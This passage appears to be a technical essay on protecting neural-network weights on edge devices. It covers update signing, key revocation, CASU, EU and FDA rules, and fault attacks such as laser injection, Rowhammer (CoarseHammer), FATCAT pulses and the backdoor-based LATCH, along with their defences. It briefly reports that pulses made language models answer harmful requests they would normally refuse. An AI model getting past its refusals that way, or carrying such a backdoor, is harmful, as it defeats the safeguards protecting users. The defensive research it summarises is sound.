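A counter does not protect a device that has been switched off for a long time. Suppose a controller leaves the warehouse with its counter at 3 when the current security version is 6. If an attacker sends it a signed version 4 image with a known bug, the controller will accept it because 4 is higher than 3. The IETF suggests either putting an expiry date in the manifest, which requires a trustworthy clock, or getting confirmation from a user or an online server. An engineer could also prevent the attack by installing the latest image before connecting the controller to the network.

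### One version for weights, thresholds and code

Combining valid parts from different releases can be dangerous. Suppose release 7 gives failing bearings a score of about 0.90 and healthy ones up to 0.60, so its threshold is 0.80. The developer retrains the network for release 8. Failing bearings now score about 0.60 and healthy ones no more than 0.30, so the threshold drops to 0.50. A device that runs the release 8 network with the release 7 threshold would miss failing bearings, because their scores of about 0.60 are below 0.80.

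| Weights | Threshold | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Release 7 | 0.80 | Stops failing motors only |
| Release 8 | 0.50 | Stops failing motors only |
| Release 8 | 0.80 | Lets failing motors run |
| Release 7 | 0.50 | Stops some healthy motors |

If the weights and threshold are signed separately, an attacker can produce the combination in either of the last two rows, even if each file has its own version counter. An attacker who controls the network connection can deliver the new weights and block the new threshold, and each file will still be the newest version the controller has received.

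The program belongs in the same update set as the weights, because a new release that prepares sensor readings differently would give old weights inputs unlike those they were trained on. The shared manifest should therefore carry one security version for all the parts, and the update should take effect for all of them at once or not at all.

On a small controller, the easiest way to do this is to build everything into a single image. This is harder with TrustZone-M, where the thresholds may be in the secure world and the network outside it. Moran notes that such chips usually have two images and must be able to update them either independently or together. MCUboot lets the maker mark one image as dependent on another, and SUIT defines a "component set", a group of parts that must change at the same time. SUIT only recommends that the device check that an update covers the whole set, so the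 maker has to make sure the device performs this check. A dependency that sets only a minimum version is also too loose for a model, since a later threshold may never have been tested with these weights.

For updates that send only the changed bytes, RFC 9124 has an optional field for the digest of the version that must already be installed. According to RFC 9124, applying such an update to the wrong version is unlikely to produce firmware that works but is vulnerable. That is reasonable for code, which will usually crash if two versions are mixed. A network whose layers come from two different versions will still run and produce plausible scores, so the field should be compulsory for weights.

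### The signing key

All of these checks accept whatever the developer's private key has signed. A thief with that key can install any model over the network on every controller that trusts the key. The IETF concedes that once attackers have compromised a trusted sender, "the possibilities for defense are limited". Keeping the key in a hardware module stops a thief from copying it, but an intruder on the build server may still be able to use the module to sign a file.

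Revocation limits the damage from a stolen signing key. Suppose the controller's OTP memory has four slots for key digests, each with a bit that permanently disables it. The maker signs with key 1 and keeps the other three private keys offline, in different places. If someone steals key 1, the maker sends an update signed with key 2 that disables slot 1. But the thief could first install a malicious image, signed with key 1, that disables the other slots. For this reason, only the bootloader should be able to write the disabling bits, and it should let an image disable a key only if the change is authorised with a different key. Even then, a malicious image that is already installed can block the download of the maker's update, and someone may have to visit the controller.

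RFC 9124 also allows delegation, in which a rarely used root key signs a statement authorising a working key to sign updates. The maker can then replace the working key without using up a slot. If a working key is stolen, though, the statement authorising it remains valid until it expires or the device records that a newer statement has replaced it.

Requiring two signatures on an update makes an attack by key theft harder, because the attacker needs both keys. A SUIT manifest can carry several signatures, but the device must require all of them to be valid. A device that accepts any one of several trusted signatures is weaker than a device with a single key, because an attacker can succeed by stealing any of the keys.

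A maker might also give the model and the thresholds separate keys. The machine-learning team would sign frequent model releases, and a safety engineer would sign the occasional new threshold. On its own this gives little protection, because a thief with the model key can sign a network that always returns 0.10 and so never reaches the threshold. The safety engineer should therefore sign the threshold together with the digest of the model tested with it. A thief with only the model key then can't produce a pair that the device will accept, and every new model needs the safety engineer's approval. This slows down releases, which is probably reasonable for a device that can stop a factory motor.

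### CASU: program memory that only an update can change

The smallest microcontrollers have neither an MPU nor TrustZone-M. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2022), in *CASU*, add a small circuit beside the processor that watches each memory access and resets the chip if it breaks one of two rules:

- Only update code in ROM may write to the installed software, or to the pointers that mark where that software is.
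- The processor may run only the installed software and the code in ROM.

The circuit also monitors DMA transfers, so hostile code can't use them to bypass it. If the weights are part of the installed software, they are as fixed as the program.

The ROM code and the maker share a secret key, K. To send an update, the maker computes a token with HMAC, a hash function that also takes a key, so that only someone who knows the key can produce the right result:

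token = HMAC(K, 0 ‖ new software)

The symbol ‖ means that one piece of data follows the other. The new software includes its version number and a random number. The installed program downloads it to an unused part of flash and calls the ROM code, which checks that the version number has increased and recomputes the token. If the token matches, the ROM code moves the pointers to the new software and computes a receipt:

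receipt = HMAC(K, 1 ‖ version ‖ random number)

The 0 and the 1 keep an attacker from passing off a token as a receipt. If a reset interrupts the installation, a flag in flash makes the ROM code restart it.

The download runs in untrusted software by design. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues argue that putting a network interface in the trusted code would expose the key to any bug in that interface. Compromised software can block an update, but it can't produce the receipt, so the maker will know something is wrong.

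A prototype on an open-source version of the MSP430, a 16-bit microcontroller, needed 99 more lookup tables and 34 more registers than the plain processor, an increase of about 5% in each. The paper's text gives these figures as the increase over VRASED, the earlier design CASU builds on, but its table lists that increase as 56 lookup tables and 2 registers. A model checker, a program that tests every state a design can reach, proved that the circuit enforces both rules. The update code adds about 140 lines of C.

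The main obstacle for neural networks is their size. Checking and installing a 734-byte program took about 200 milliseconds, and most of that time grows with the size of the program. On the same processor, 23 kB of weights would take up to about six seconds. Any interrupt during the check resets the chip, so the motor controller would have to stop the motor first. Two copies of those weights would also fill most of the 64 kB the processor can address, and even one copy of the 78 kB network wouldn't fit.

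CASU does not give new software a trial run. Once the new software is installed, the old version is no longer authorised, and the maker can restore it only by sending it again under a higher version number. This avoids having to decide when to advance the counter, but if a new model broke the download routine, the maker could not repair the controller remotely.

The shared key is a weakness too. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues found that the MSP430 was too slow even to verify public-key signatures, so each device has to store a key that can also authorise updates. Software outside the ROM can't read the key, but the design doesn't protect against physical attacks. Each controller therefore needs its own K, because a laboratory that extracted a common key from one controller could update them all.

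CASU also leaves SRAM unprotected, so an attacker may still be able to change intermediate results there. On a chip with a separate flash controller, the circuit would also need to monitor that controller's registers.

### Freezing the model, and the law

Permanent storage avoids most of this, since a device that cannot be updated needs no signing key, counter or spare slot. But it is hard to know beforehand that a device will never need an update. A model trained on last year's motors is a poor candidate for permanent storage, and so is any program that connects to a network.

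The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation, now pushes manufacturers to provide updates. It covers most products that connect to a device or a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the remaining duties take effect, they must also deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time, and keep each security update available for at least ten years.

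The Act requires that security updates can fix vulnerabilities "where applicable", in light of the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so it doesn't ban frozen models outright. It also requires protection against unauthorised changes to programs and configuration. A manufacturer could perhaps justify locking the weights if it can still update the accompanying program. It is less clear whether a network's blind spot counts as a vulnerability. It seems to if an attacker can exploit it, but a network's failure to detect a rare fault may fall under product safety law instead.

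Medical devices fall outside the Act because the EU has separate rules for them. In the United States, a law of December 2022 requires makers of connected medical devices to provide updates and patches for known vulnerabilities, so they cannot easily freeze the software of, say, an infusion pump. Yet a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and retraining a model can easily be such a change.

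The same law lets the maker avoid this with a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the planned changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance on AI in medical devices, a plan has to describe each change, how the maker will develop and test it, and its benefits and risks. The maker of a pump could promise to retrain its alarm model on more patients while keeping the same inputs and purpose, and to release a new version only if it detects at least as many blockages as the old one. It could then install that version without a new application.

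The pump's circuits cannot check whether an update follows the plan, so it makes sense to enforce the plan at signing. The person who holds the second key can refuse to sign until the test results meet the plan's limits.

### Devices that keep learning

Some devices adjust their own weights after deployment. A motor controller, for example, might learn the normal vibration of the machine it is bolted to. Rajapakse, Karunanayake and Ahmed (2022), in *Intelligence at the Extreme Edge*, call a small model "static" if it never changes after deployment, and "reformable" if it can improve through updates or by adapting on the device. They argue that static models perform worse over time because real-world data changes.

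If a device keeps learning after deployment, its weights can't be read-only, and the developer can't sign the new values in advance. An attacker who controls the sensor's input can gradually train the network to treat a failing motor as normal, without writing to memory. Ordinary wear can have the same effect if the controller keeps learning while a bearing deteriorates over six months.

The maker can limit the damage by letting the device learn only a small correction. Suppose the last layer combines 16 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and turns their weighted sum into a score:

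score = 1 / (1 + e^−sum)

Everything else stays signed and read-only, and each of the 16 weights may move by at most 0.01 from its signed value. The sum can then change by no more than

16 × 0.01 = 0.16

The alarm threshold, a score of 0.80, corresponds to a sum of about 1.39. If the signed model's sum is above 1.55, a score of about 0.825, the adapted model will still exceed the threshold, apart from a small rounding error. Learning can therefore suppress an alarm only when the signed model's score is between 0.80 and 0.825.

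The program should apply the limit each time it uses a correction, not only when it learns one. If protected code computes the last layer and caps each correction at 0.01, hostile software that writes directly to the corrections still can't shift a weight by more than that. The limit must also be measured from the signed weights. If it were measured from the previous night's values, a weight could move by 0.30 in a month of nightly steps.

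Such a narrow limit allows little learning and doesn't extend well to earlier layers, where small changes can grow on their way to the output. A maker who wants more adaptation can keep the signed network running beside the adapted one and cut the power if either score passes the threshold. The adapted network can then only add alarms, however badly it learns. The controller would need enough memory for both networks and enough time to run them, and an attacker could still train the adapted network to stop healthy motors.

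## Faults that alter weights without writing to storage

Locks, signatures and memory protection control who can change the stored weights, but they don't guarantee that the processor reads those weights correctly. A laser can change a weight while the processor reads it from flash. On devices with DRAM, ordinary software can flip bits in weights it doesn't have permission to write.

### A laser aimed at flash

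The chip reads a flash cell by comparing the current through it with a reference, and a current above the reference counts as a 1. Laser light adds current in the transistor it hits, so a cell that holds a 0 can read as a 1. The stored charge stays the same, and the next read gives the correct bit.

Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, used a laser to alter data read from flash memory without writing to it. Their target was a microcontroller with an Arm Cortex-M3 processor and 128 kB of flash. They moved the laser across the memory while a short test program read 32-bit words. Depending on its position, the laser set any one of the 32 bits to 1, and two beams set two chosen bits at once. They could not turn a 1 into a 0. The program contained no neural network, so the experiment measured the precision of the faults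 but not their effect on model accuracy.

The laser only sets bits to 1, so its effect depends on the weight's value. Setting the top bit changes the code 50 to −78 but leaves a negative weight unchanged, because its top bit is already 1.

Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, attacked working networks on a similar chip. The largest network had 620 parameters and recognised handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. They used a simulation to find the 20 weights whose top bits mattered most, then fired the laser only when the processor read those weights. Setting five bits, 0.1% of the network's 4,960, cut the accuracy to 39%. Setting ten cut it to 25%, and further faults made no difference.

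The flash on this chip delivers four 8-bit weights in each 32-bit word, and a stationary beam always hits the same position in the word. One beam could therefore reach only a quarter of the weights during a computation, and two beams could reach half. Dumont and colleagues expect larger networks to be vulnerable too. They think the harder problem is working out how a more complex chip arranges its flash.

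The researchers knew all the weights, had milled away the chip's packaging, and had added a signal to the program to trigger the laser. They describe themselves as evaluators testing a worst case, so their figures are better read as a measure of the network's fragility than as a forecast of real attacks.

Such a fault would get past the motor controller's signature check at start-up, because the flash contents are genuine and the laser is off during the check. But the fault lasts for only one read, so the attacker would have to fire the laser at every chosen weight again for each new score. In a controller that copies its weights to SRAM, however, a bit misread during the copy stays wrong until the next restart unless the device checks the finished copy.

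### Rowhammer and the search for the worst bits

DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory has to refresh it many times a second. Rapidly accessing one row of cells makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster, and some bits there can flip before the next refresh. This effect is called Rowhammer.

A program that uses Rowhammer accesses only its own memory, so the hardware that checks permissions allows every access, even if a neighbouring row holds another program's read-only weights. An unprivileged application can therefore change data it has no permission to write, and the attacker does not need physical access to the device.

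The attacker can flip bits only in weak cells, whose positions are fixed when the memory is made. Early attacks on neural networks depended on flipping particular bits. Attackers searched for the most damaging flips using the network's gradients, which measure how much each parameter affects the network's errors. Dumont and colleagues describe a simulation in which 13 flips among 93 million bits cut an image-recognition network's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

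DeepHammer (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) carried out such a search with Rowhammer on a real Intel computer. The attacker had to know the weights, have test data and be able to open the model file. The attack also worked only if the bits it needed to flip were in memory cells vulnerable to Rowhammer.

Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, describe an attack called CoarseHammer that avoids most of these requirements. It needs the network's structure but not its weights or any test data. It targets the few parameters that quantized networks keep at high precision, such as 32-bit biases, and can use a flip in any of their bits.

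### Why biases matter more than weights

Flipping bit k of a bias changes its real value by

shift = scale × 2^k

With the motor controller's bias scale of 0.0005, the changes are:

| Flipped bit of the bias | Change in the integer | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 0.064 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 1.024 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 16.384 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524.288 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 536,871 |

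A weight can't do as much. Flipping its top bit changes the code by 128, and the processor multiplies that by an input of at most 255 steps. The sum therefore changes by no more than

128 × 255 = 32,640

in the same integer units. Flipping bit 15 of the bias changes it by 32,768, whatever the input. Any of the 17 bits from 15 to 31 thus does more to an output than the worst possible flip in a weight, and this holds for any choice of scales.

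If the layer's outputs span 12.75 (255 steps of 0.05), each of those 17 flips also forces the output to one end of its range. An attacker who flips a random bit of a bias therefore has a 53% chance (17 in 32) of forcing the output to an extreme. Flipping a random bit of a weight is far less likely to do this, and the chance depends on the sensor reading.

Abumandour and colleagues compared bit flips in biases and 8-bit weights on six convolutional networks, which recognised images or spoken commands. The squared change in a network's raw outputs was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical bias as for a flip in a typical 8-bit weight. But random flips rarely hit a bias, because 8-bit values make up between 90.3% and 99.8% of the networks' bits. After 64 random flips, median accuracy had hardly changed for five of the six networks. Earlier researchers' conclusion that quantization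 protects a network from bit flips therefore holds for random errors, but quantization offers little protection against an attacker who can target the biases.

### How often CoarseHammer works

Abumandour and colleagues first tested an ideal case in which every flip the attacker wants succeeds. They counted a run as successful if it left the network no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. With up to 32 flips, at least 89.8% of runs succeeded on each of the six convolutional networks. With up to 64 flips, at least 81.5% succeeded on each of four large language models, where the attack targeted other high-precision parameters. On every model, the median successful run needed at most 24 flips.

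Real memory is less obliging, which is where accepting any bit helps. Suppose one cell in 100 million is weak, and the attacker has tested 1 GiB, or 262,144 pages of 4 KiB each. To flip one particular bit, the attacker needs a page with a weak cell in exactly the right position:

262,144 / 100,000,000 ≈ 0.26%

If any of 1,100 bits on the page will do, the expected number of suitable pages rises to about 2.9, and the chance of finding at least one is

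1 − e^−2.9 ≈ 94%

In simulations of memory with very few weak cells, CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while DeepHammer and two other attacks never succeeded. The least vulnerable of 40 memory modules in an earlier survey had 11 times as many weak cells as the simulated memory. DeepHammer still does better in some cases if the attacker only wants to reduce accuracy by a tenth.

The researchers then ran the whole attack on an Intel desktop computer with up-to-date software and built-in protection against Rowhammer. The accuracy of the 22,600-parameter speech network fell from 92.0% to a median of 9.9%, and that of the 77,700-parameter image network from 78.0% to 10.5%. A much larger image network, ResNet50, fell from 96.1% to 21.6%, still above guessing. All four language models dropped to 25%, the level of guessing on a multiple-choice test.

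These are medians, so they don't show how often the attack reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Small networks were also harder to hit, because their biases fill only a small part of a page. The most limited version of the attack flipped a bit in the two smallest networks in fewer than half of attempts, and the most extensive version did so in at least 83%. The tests also ran on a desktop rather than an edge device, though Horvath and colleagues cite earlier Rowhammer attacks on the kind of memory used in phones.

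Further training does not reliably remove the damage. Abumandour and colleagues kept training the six networks while flipping up to four bits in each pass through the data. Four of the networks dropped to chance accuracy in every run. The other two recovered part of their accuracy between flips, but 92% of one network's runs and 44% of the other's still ended at chance. A device that keeps learning after deployment would therefore need protection for its biases too.

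### Two defences against the flips

Ranger, an existing defence, limits each layer's outputs to the largest value seen on normal data. It left CoarseHammer's success rate unchanged on all six convolutional networks, because networks with 8-bit outputs already cut off values outside nearly the same range. The enormous bias puts the corrupted output at the limit for every input, and Ranger allows values at the limit. Stricter limits for each channel reduced the success rate on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but it stayed above 96% on the other five networks.

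DeepDyve runs a smaller second network beside the main one and repeats the computation if their answers differ. After researchers corrupted each network with 20 bit flips, DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs. Before the attack, it had flagged 9% of correct answers. Repeating the computation didn't help because it used the same corrupted parameters.

That counts as a failure if the aim is to keep the network working. But for a motor controller, a second network that suddenly disagrees with almost every score would still be a useful warning. The device could stop the motor and reload the model from its stored copy, which Rowhammer hasn't changed.

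### Why most microcontrollers escape Rowhammer

The motor controller has no DRAM, so Rowhammer doesn't apply to it. An SRAM cell actively holds its bit while the power is on, and flash traps its charge behind an insulator. Dumont and colleagues likewise note that earlier research on neural networks had tested Rowhammer only on machines with DRAM.

Microcontrollers with extra memory are a possible exception. Some boards add a pseudo-static RAM chip, which behaves like SRAM from the outside but stores its bits in DRAM cells. A maker who puts weights or biases there can't assume they are safe. Keeping the biases in on-chip SRAM would take little space, even if the rest of the model had to be stored off-chip.

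### Electromagnetic pulses and a robot arm

Larger edge chips can't avoid DRAM so easily, and encrypting it doesn't keep the data intact. Horvath and colleagues use the name FATCAT for their electromagnetic attacks on Nvidia's Jetson boards, including the one that erased a layer of a model during loading. They assumed that the target had authenticated start-up, protected weight files and encrypted DRAM. The attacker has no software access and sends a pulse into the memory or its connections on the main chip.

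The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes. If a pulse changes even one encrypted bit, the whole block decrypts to random bytes. In a model with 16-bit floating-point weights, this replaces eight weights with random numbers. In one test, weights smaller than 0.05 turned into values such as −24,768. Without encryption, the same pulse might corrupt fewer weights and produce fewer extreme values, but the researchers left that comparison for later work.

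To see what this could do to a machine, they used a Jetson Orin Nano that controlled a robot arm with six joints. Its model, SmolVLA, turns camera images and a written task into motor commands. The task was to pick up a red cube and put it in a box. They sent one pulse during each of 163 loads of the model:

| Outcome | Share | Approximate number of loads |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1.2% of all loads | 2 |
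| Corrupted weights | 17% of all loads | 27 |
| Invalid output | 59% of corrupted loads | 16 |
| Erratic motion | 33% of corrupted loads | 9 |
| Small change in motion | The remaining corrupted loads | 2 |

The erratic plans differed from the correct ones by 106° to 192° in at least one joint. The faults lasted until the robot reloaded the model.

Invalid output is the less dangerous result, because the robot's standard software stops when it receives a value that isn't a number. The researchers changed the software to ignore such output and continue. The erratic motion is more serious. It occurred in about one load in 18, and the output that caused it passed the software's check.

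Pulses during normal operation had shorter effects. Each corrupted one batch of commands, and the arm usually returned to its task within about two seconds. Some corrupted batches caused plausible but wrong movements, and a few caused violent ones. In one recording, the arm rose suddenly and lunged toward a hand reaching into the box.

Horvath and colleagues imagine an attacker who places a small probe beside the robot during maintenance, but their own experiments also required removing the heatsink or enclosure and cooling the chip with a fan. A visitor could hardly do this unnoticed on a working production line. The equipment is a smaller obstacle, because a set-up costing less than $1,000 also caused faults on the Orin Nano in their tests.

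They also found that pulses could make small language models answer some harmful requests they would normally refuse. Their simulations of quantized models suggest the same weakness as CoarseHammer, that corrupting one scale shared by a block of weights could erase that block's contribution or ruin the model.

### Skipping an instruction

An attacker can also disturb the program that uses the weights without changing the weights themselves. Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, made a Cortex-M4 microcontroller skip a single instruction. Their network had 70,914 parameters and sorted pictures of clothing into ten categories. It was only 77% accurate on the 100 test pictures, partly because the software library sometimes let numbers overflow.

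One attack targeted the instruction that prepares a bias in a later layer, making the program use a wrong and often much larger number instead of the bias. Accuracy fell to between 26% and 41% with a laser, depending on which of four biases was attacked, and to between 35% and 56% with an electromagnetic pulse. Disturbing one of these biases made the network classify about half of the pictures as "T-shirt".

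Attacking the activation function, which replaces negative results with zero, reduced accuracy less, to 74% with laser faults and 61% with electromagnetic ones. The two methods differed because of extra errors that the simulation did not predict, so a maker who tests only in simulation could miss some of the damage.

When a fault made the program leave the first layer's loop too early, the old results stayed in memory and the network repeated its previous answer. Gaine and colleagues give the example of a device that recognises an authorised person and then, after a fault, accepts a stranger. They recommend clearing the memory between computations. A single repeated answer is enough to open a lock, whereas on a motor controller it would last only until the next computation.

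The suggested protection for biases is to reset any value outside fixed limits, which restored the original accuracy in a simulation. Ranger instead replaces an excessive value with the limit itself, which can leave the output stuck at that limit. Resetting may therefore be better, though the test covered only four biases in one network.

These experiments were easier than a real attack because the researchers' program signalled when to inject the fault. The researchers estimate that the laser bench cost about €100,000 and the electromagnetic one about €30,000. One cheaper method is to disturb a microcontroller's clock. Hommes and colleagues describe earlier attacks in which this made a network give the same answer to every input.

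### LATCH and the prepared backdoor

Most of these faults make a network worse in a way that testing might reveal. With LATCH, Hommes and colleagues wanted one fault to produce one chosen answer. This requires the attacker to plant a backdoor in the model before the maker installs it, either through the training data or by editing the finished weights.

The backdoor responds to an unusual value in one byte of the network's input or intermediate results. That value doesn't occur in normal use, so the model behaves as expected. A precisely timed pulse creates the value, and the network then outputs the answer the attacker chose. The same fault did not reduce the accuracy of a network without the backdoor.

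Hommes and colleagues tested LATCH on Cortex-M4 microcontrollers with networks that recognised digits or everyday objects. Electromagnetic pulses produced the right value in 5.8% to 34.3% of attempts, depending on the target. Voltage glitches succeeded in 32.2% of attempts on the input and in almost all attempts on the intermediate results. Once the fault succeeded, the backdoor worked every time. One of the more difficult targets required a median of six attempts before a success.

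When the trigger was in the second layer, only one of four established methods for finding backdoors detected it in the digit network, and none detected it in the object-recognition network. Most of these methods look for suspicious inputs, but here the input is ordinary.

To protect the code that copies the input, a manufacturer can have it read each byte twice, compare the results and check the stored value. Hommes and colleagues tested such code with 500 pulses. It detected a fault in 21.4% of the tests, and no single fault succeeded. The protection is designed for one fault at a time and doesn't cover the rest of the network.

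LATCH is less practical than its success rates suggest. The attacker needs influence over the model, a copy of the hardware to prepare on, and equipment beside the target when the model makes the chosen decision. The attack also depends on how the program carries out each computation, so a firmware update could force the attacker to repeat the preparation.

### Comparing the attacks

The attacks differ most in whether someone has to be near the device and in how long the damage lasts.

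| Attack | Access | Equipment | How long the fault lasts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser on flash reads | Opened chip | Laser bench, about €100,000 | One read | One or two chosen bits, which can only change to 1 |
| DeepHammer | Program on the same computer, knowledge of the weights and access to the model file | None | Until fresh data replaces the copy in DRAM | Particular bits |
| CoarseHammer | Program on the same computer and knowledge of the network's structure | None | Until the model reloads | Any bit of a high-precision parameter |
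| FATCAT during loading | Heatsink or enclosure removed | Pulse generator; a set-up under $1,000 also caused faults | Until the model reloads | A chosen part of the model, with random values |
| FATCAT during use | The same | The same | Usually one batch of commands | A chosen stage of the computation, with random values |
| Instruction skip | Close to the chip for electromagnetic pulses; opened chip for a laser | About €30,000 or €100,000 | Usually one computation | One chosen instruction |
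| LATCH | A backdoored model and physical access to the device | Electromagnetic or voltage-glitch equipment | One computation | One byte changed to a usable value |

The prices are for the researchers' own test benches or examples they gave, and an attacker could spend less. Courdesses attacked the RP2350 with a home-built laser that cost under €1,000. Preparation can take much longer than the attack, especially if the attacker has to find a sensitive spot on an undocumented chip.

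A saboteur who wants a motor to run until it breaks gains little from changing one score, because the controller soon computes another. They would have to leave equipment in place to repeat the fault for as long as the bearing is failing, and someone with that much access might find it easier to disconnect the sensor. A robot that loads its model into DRAM is a better target, since one successful pulse at start-up can affect every movement until the next reload.

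Rowhammer is the only method in this section that an attacker can use remotely, and it requires first getting a program onto the device. A maker who needs DRAM should therefore check what other software will run alongside the model and whether customers or suppliers can install their own.

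## Detecting altered weights at run time

Rowhammer and electromagnetic pulses change weights without going through the circuits that a lock or a memory rule controls, so a device that faces such attacks has to detect the change afterwards, preferably before the network's next score reaches the relay. Encryption alone does not detect the change. Altered ciphertext often decrypts to nonsense, but the device will keep computing with it unless something checks the result.

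### Flipping a bit of an encrypted weight

In counter mode, a common way of using the AES cipher, the chip encrypts a series of counter values to produce a keystream of random-looking bits. It combines the keystream with the data by exclusive or, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. Decryption repeats the operation with the same keystream. Suppose a weight has the code 18 and the keystream byte happens to be 01011100:

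weight: 00010010 (18)  
keystream: 01011100  
ciphertext: 01001110

An attacker flips the top bit of the ciphertext, and the chip decrypts the result:

altered ciphertext: 11001110  
keystream: 01011100  
decrypted weight: 10010010 (−110)

With a scale of 0.01, the weight has changed from 0.18 to −1.10. The attacker didn't need the key or the keystream. An attacker who knows the original weight, perhaps because the maker started from a public model, can also choose the new value, because flipping a bit in the ciphertext flips the same bit in the weight.

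With AES-XTS, which is common in disk encryption, flipping one encrypted bit randomises a whole 16-byte block, as it does on the Jetson boards with encrypted DRAM. The attacker can't control the result but changes 16 weights at once. The damage is worse in a block of four 32-bit biases, because in the motor controller's network more than 99.9% of random 32-bit numbers would pin a bias's output to one end of its range. AES-XTS also does not detect an old block that an attacker puts back at its original address, provided the key has not changed.

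### Encryption on the STM32N6 and in Tessera

The STM32N6's neural accelerator can decrypt weights as it fetches them from external memory, which adds three or four cycles of latency. STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU* recommends this for protecting intellectual property. Decryption depends on a 128-bit key and the memory address, so encrypted weights moved to another address decrypt to the wrong values. Neither that document nor the step-by-step guide, *How to start with Weights encryption using ST Neural-ART NPU*, describes an integrity check, so the accelerator would presumably compute with the wrong values. The documents also don't name the cipher, so it is unclear whether flipping a bit in the encrypted weights would make a precise change to one weight or scramble several.

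The supplied software fixes every encryption setting except the key. If the maker uses one key for all releases, a layer from release 7 should therefore decrypt correctly at the same address under release 8, and an attacker could combine layers from both releases. The feature also leaves the accelerator's command program unencrypted.

A device could simply copy a small network into on-chip memory and check it there. The accelerator has four on-chip memory banks of 448 kB each, so a 78 kB network would fit in one of them. Encryption in the external flash would then only have to keep the weights secret.

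Larger chips can't always do this. *Tessera*, published in April 2026, deals with edge chips whose processor and accelerator share DRAM. On one of them, a Jetson AGX Xavier, a program with administrator rights read every weight of three networks from the shared memory without exploiting any bug. Tessera keeps the weights encrypted in DRAM and decrypts each 64-byte piece on its way into the accelerator's private memory.

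Tessera encrypts model weights in counter mode, which stops theft but does not protect their integrity. The paper calls this "a security-critical gap" and describes fixing it as the most urgent work before production. It proposes an authentication tag for each piece of the weights and a hash tree above the tags, with any mismatch halting the transfer. The proposal is still a sketch, without a full design or timings.

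Tessera is projected to reach 98.4% of the memory's peak bandwidth, but that figure covers encryption alone and comes from a performance model rather than a finished chip. Checking tags would probably slow it down, because the chip can prepare a keystream while it waits for the DRAM but can't finish a tag until the data arrive.

### Codes that catch a few flips

The check with the least overhead is an error-correcting code. The memory stores a few extra bits with each word and recomputes them on every read. A typical code corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two, because its valid words all differ in at least four bits. Three flips can leave a word one bit away from a different valid word, so the memory "corrects" it to the wrong value. Four flips can turn one valid word into another, which the check does not detect.

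Error-correcting codes have no key. If hostile software writes a new weight in the ordinary way, the memory computes new check bits for it and the next read shows no error. Error correction therefore protects against faults but not against unauthorised writes.

*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) protects weights with a code designed around how attackers flip bits. In 7,500 simulated attacks, about 80% of the changes to 8-bit weights involved the top bit. DeepNcode therefore stores each weight as a longer codeword, chosen so that values differing only in the top bit have codewords that differ in as many bits as possible. Changing a 4-bit weight from 5 to −3 normally takes one bit flip, but it takes seven in DeepNcode's 7-bit code.

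Attacks on 8-bit networks needed up to 12.4 times as many bit flips when the weights were encoded, and attacks on 4-bit networks up to 7.6 times as many. The encoding takes between 50% and 125% more memory, which would be hard to find on a microcontroller. An attacker who knows the code can also pick targets that need fewer flips. In the 7-bit code, for example, three flips are enough to turn −8 into 1.

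A more recent design needs no extra memory. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, start from the problem that an informed attacker can aim more flips at one codeword than the code can correct. Their method has three parts:

- It finds the layers that suffer most from bit flips and computes check bits for the top bits of their weights.
- It hides the check bits in the lowest bits of weights in sturdier layers, where a small change hardly matters.
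- It uses a secret key to decide which weights share a codeword, so an attacker can't tell which flips would overload one.

In the strongest version, each codeword covers the top four bits of 12 weights, and the code can correct up to 12 errors per codeword. Flipping only sign bits causes at most one error per weight, so the code can repair any number of these flips in the layers it protects.

Rahaman and colleagues tested a lighter version against 500 chosen bit flips in an image-recognition network. The flips had cut its accuracy to 10.1%, about the level of guessing, and the correction restored it to 94.9%. A circuit that detects single flips as the weights load would add 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator and cause no delay.

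The weak point of Rahaman and colleagues' method is its assumption that errors land in the protected layers and that the layers carrying the check bits stay clean. An attacker who can reach all of the memory can alter those layers too. The method also covers weights, whereas CoarseHammer targeted biases and scales. A manufacturer who uses the method should embed the check bits before signing the model, because embedding them changes some of the weights.

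### Recomputing the digest

The device already has a signed digest of its model for the start-up check, and a timer can trigger protected code to repeat that check while the device runs. A SHA-256 digest detects any number of bit flips, as well as changes made by ordinary software writes, but computing it takes processor time.

At the rate of VECODI's prototype, which needed 77 milliseconds for a 76 kB network, including some decryption, the larger of the two networks considered for the motor controller would take

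77 ms × 78 / 76 ≈ 79 ms

Once a minute, that is 0.13% of the processor's time. Once a second, it is nearly 8%.

A model of 1 GB on a larger chip is another matter. In *Tessera*'s measurements, a Jetson AGX Orin took 12.1 nanoseconds to produce an AES keystream for 64 bytes. A check that ran at that speed would need

1,000,000,000 / 64 × 12.1 ns ≈ 0.19 s

SHA-256 is a different computation and may well be slower. The check also has to read the whole model from DRAM, which competes with inference for memory bandwidth. A robot that sends its joints new commands many times a second could act on corrupted weights for a while before the check finished.

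Developers of neural-network defences have tried to cut this cost with shorter checksums. Velčický and colleagues quote the claims for two of them on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network:

| Defence | Detection rate | Extra computation | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR, a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights | 96.1% | Under 1% | 5.6 kB |
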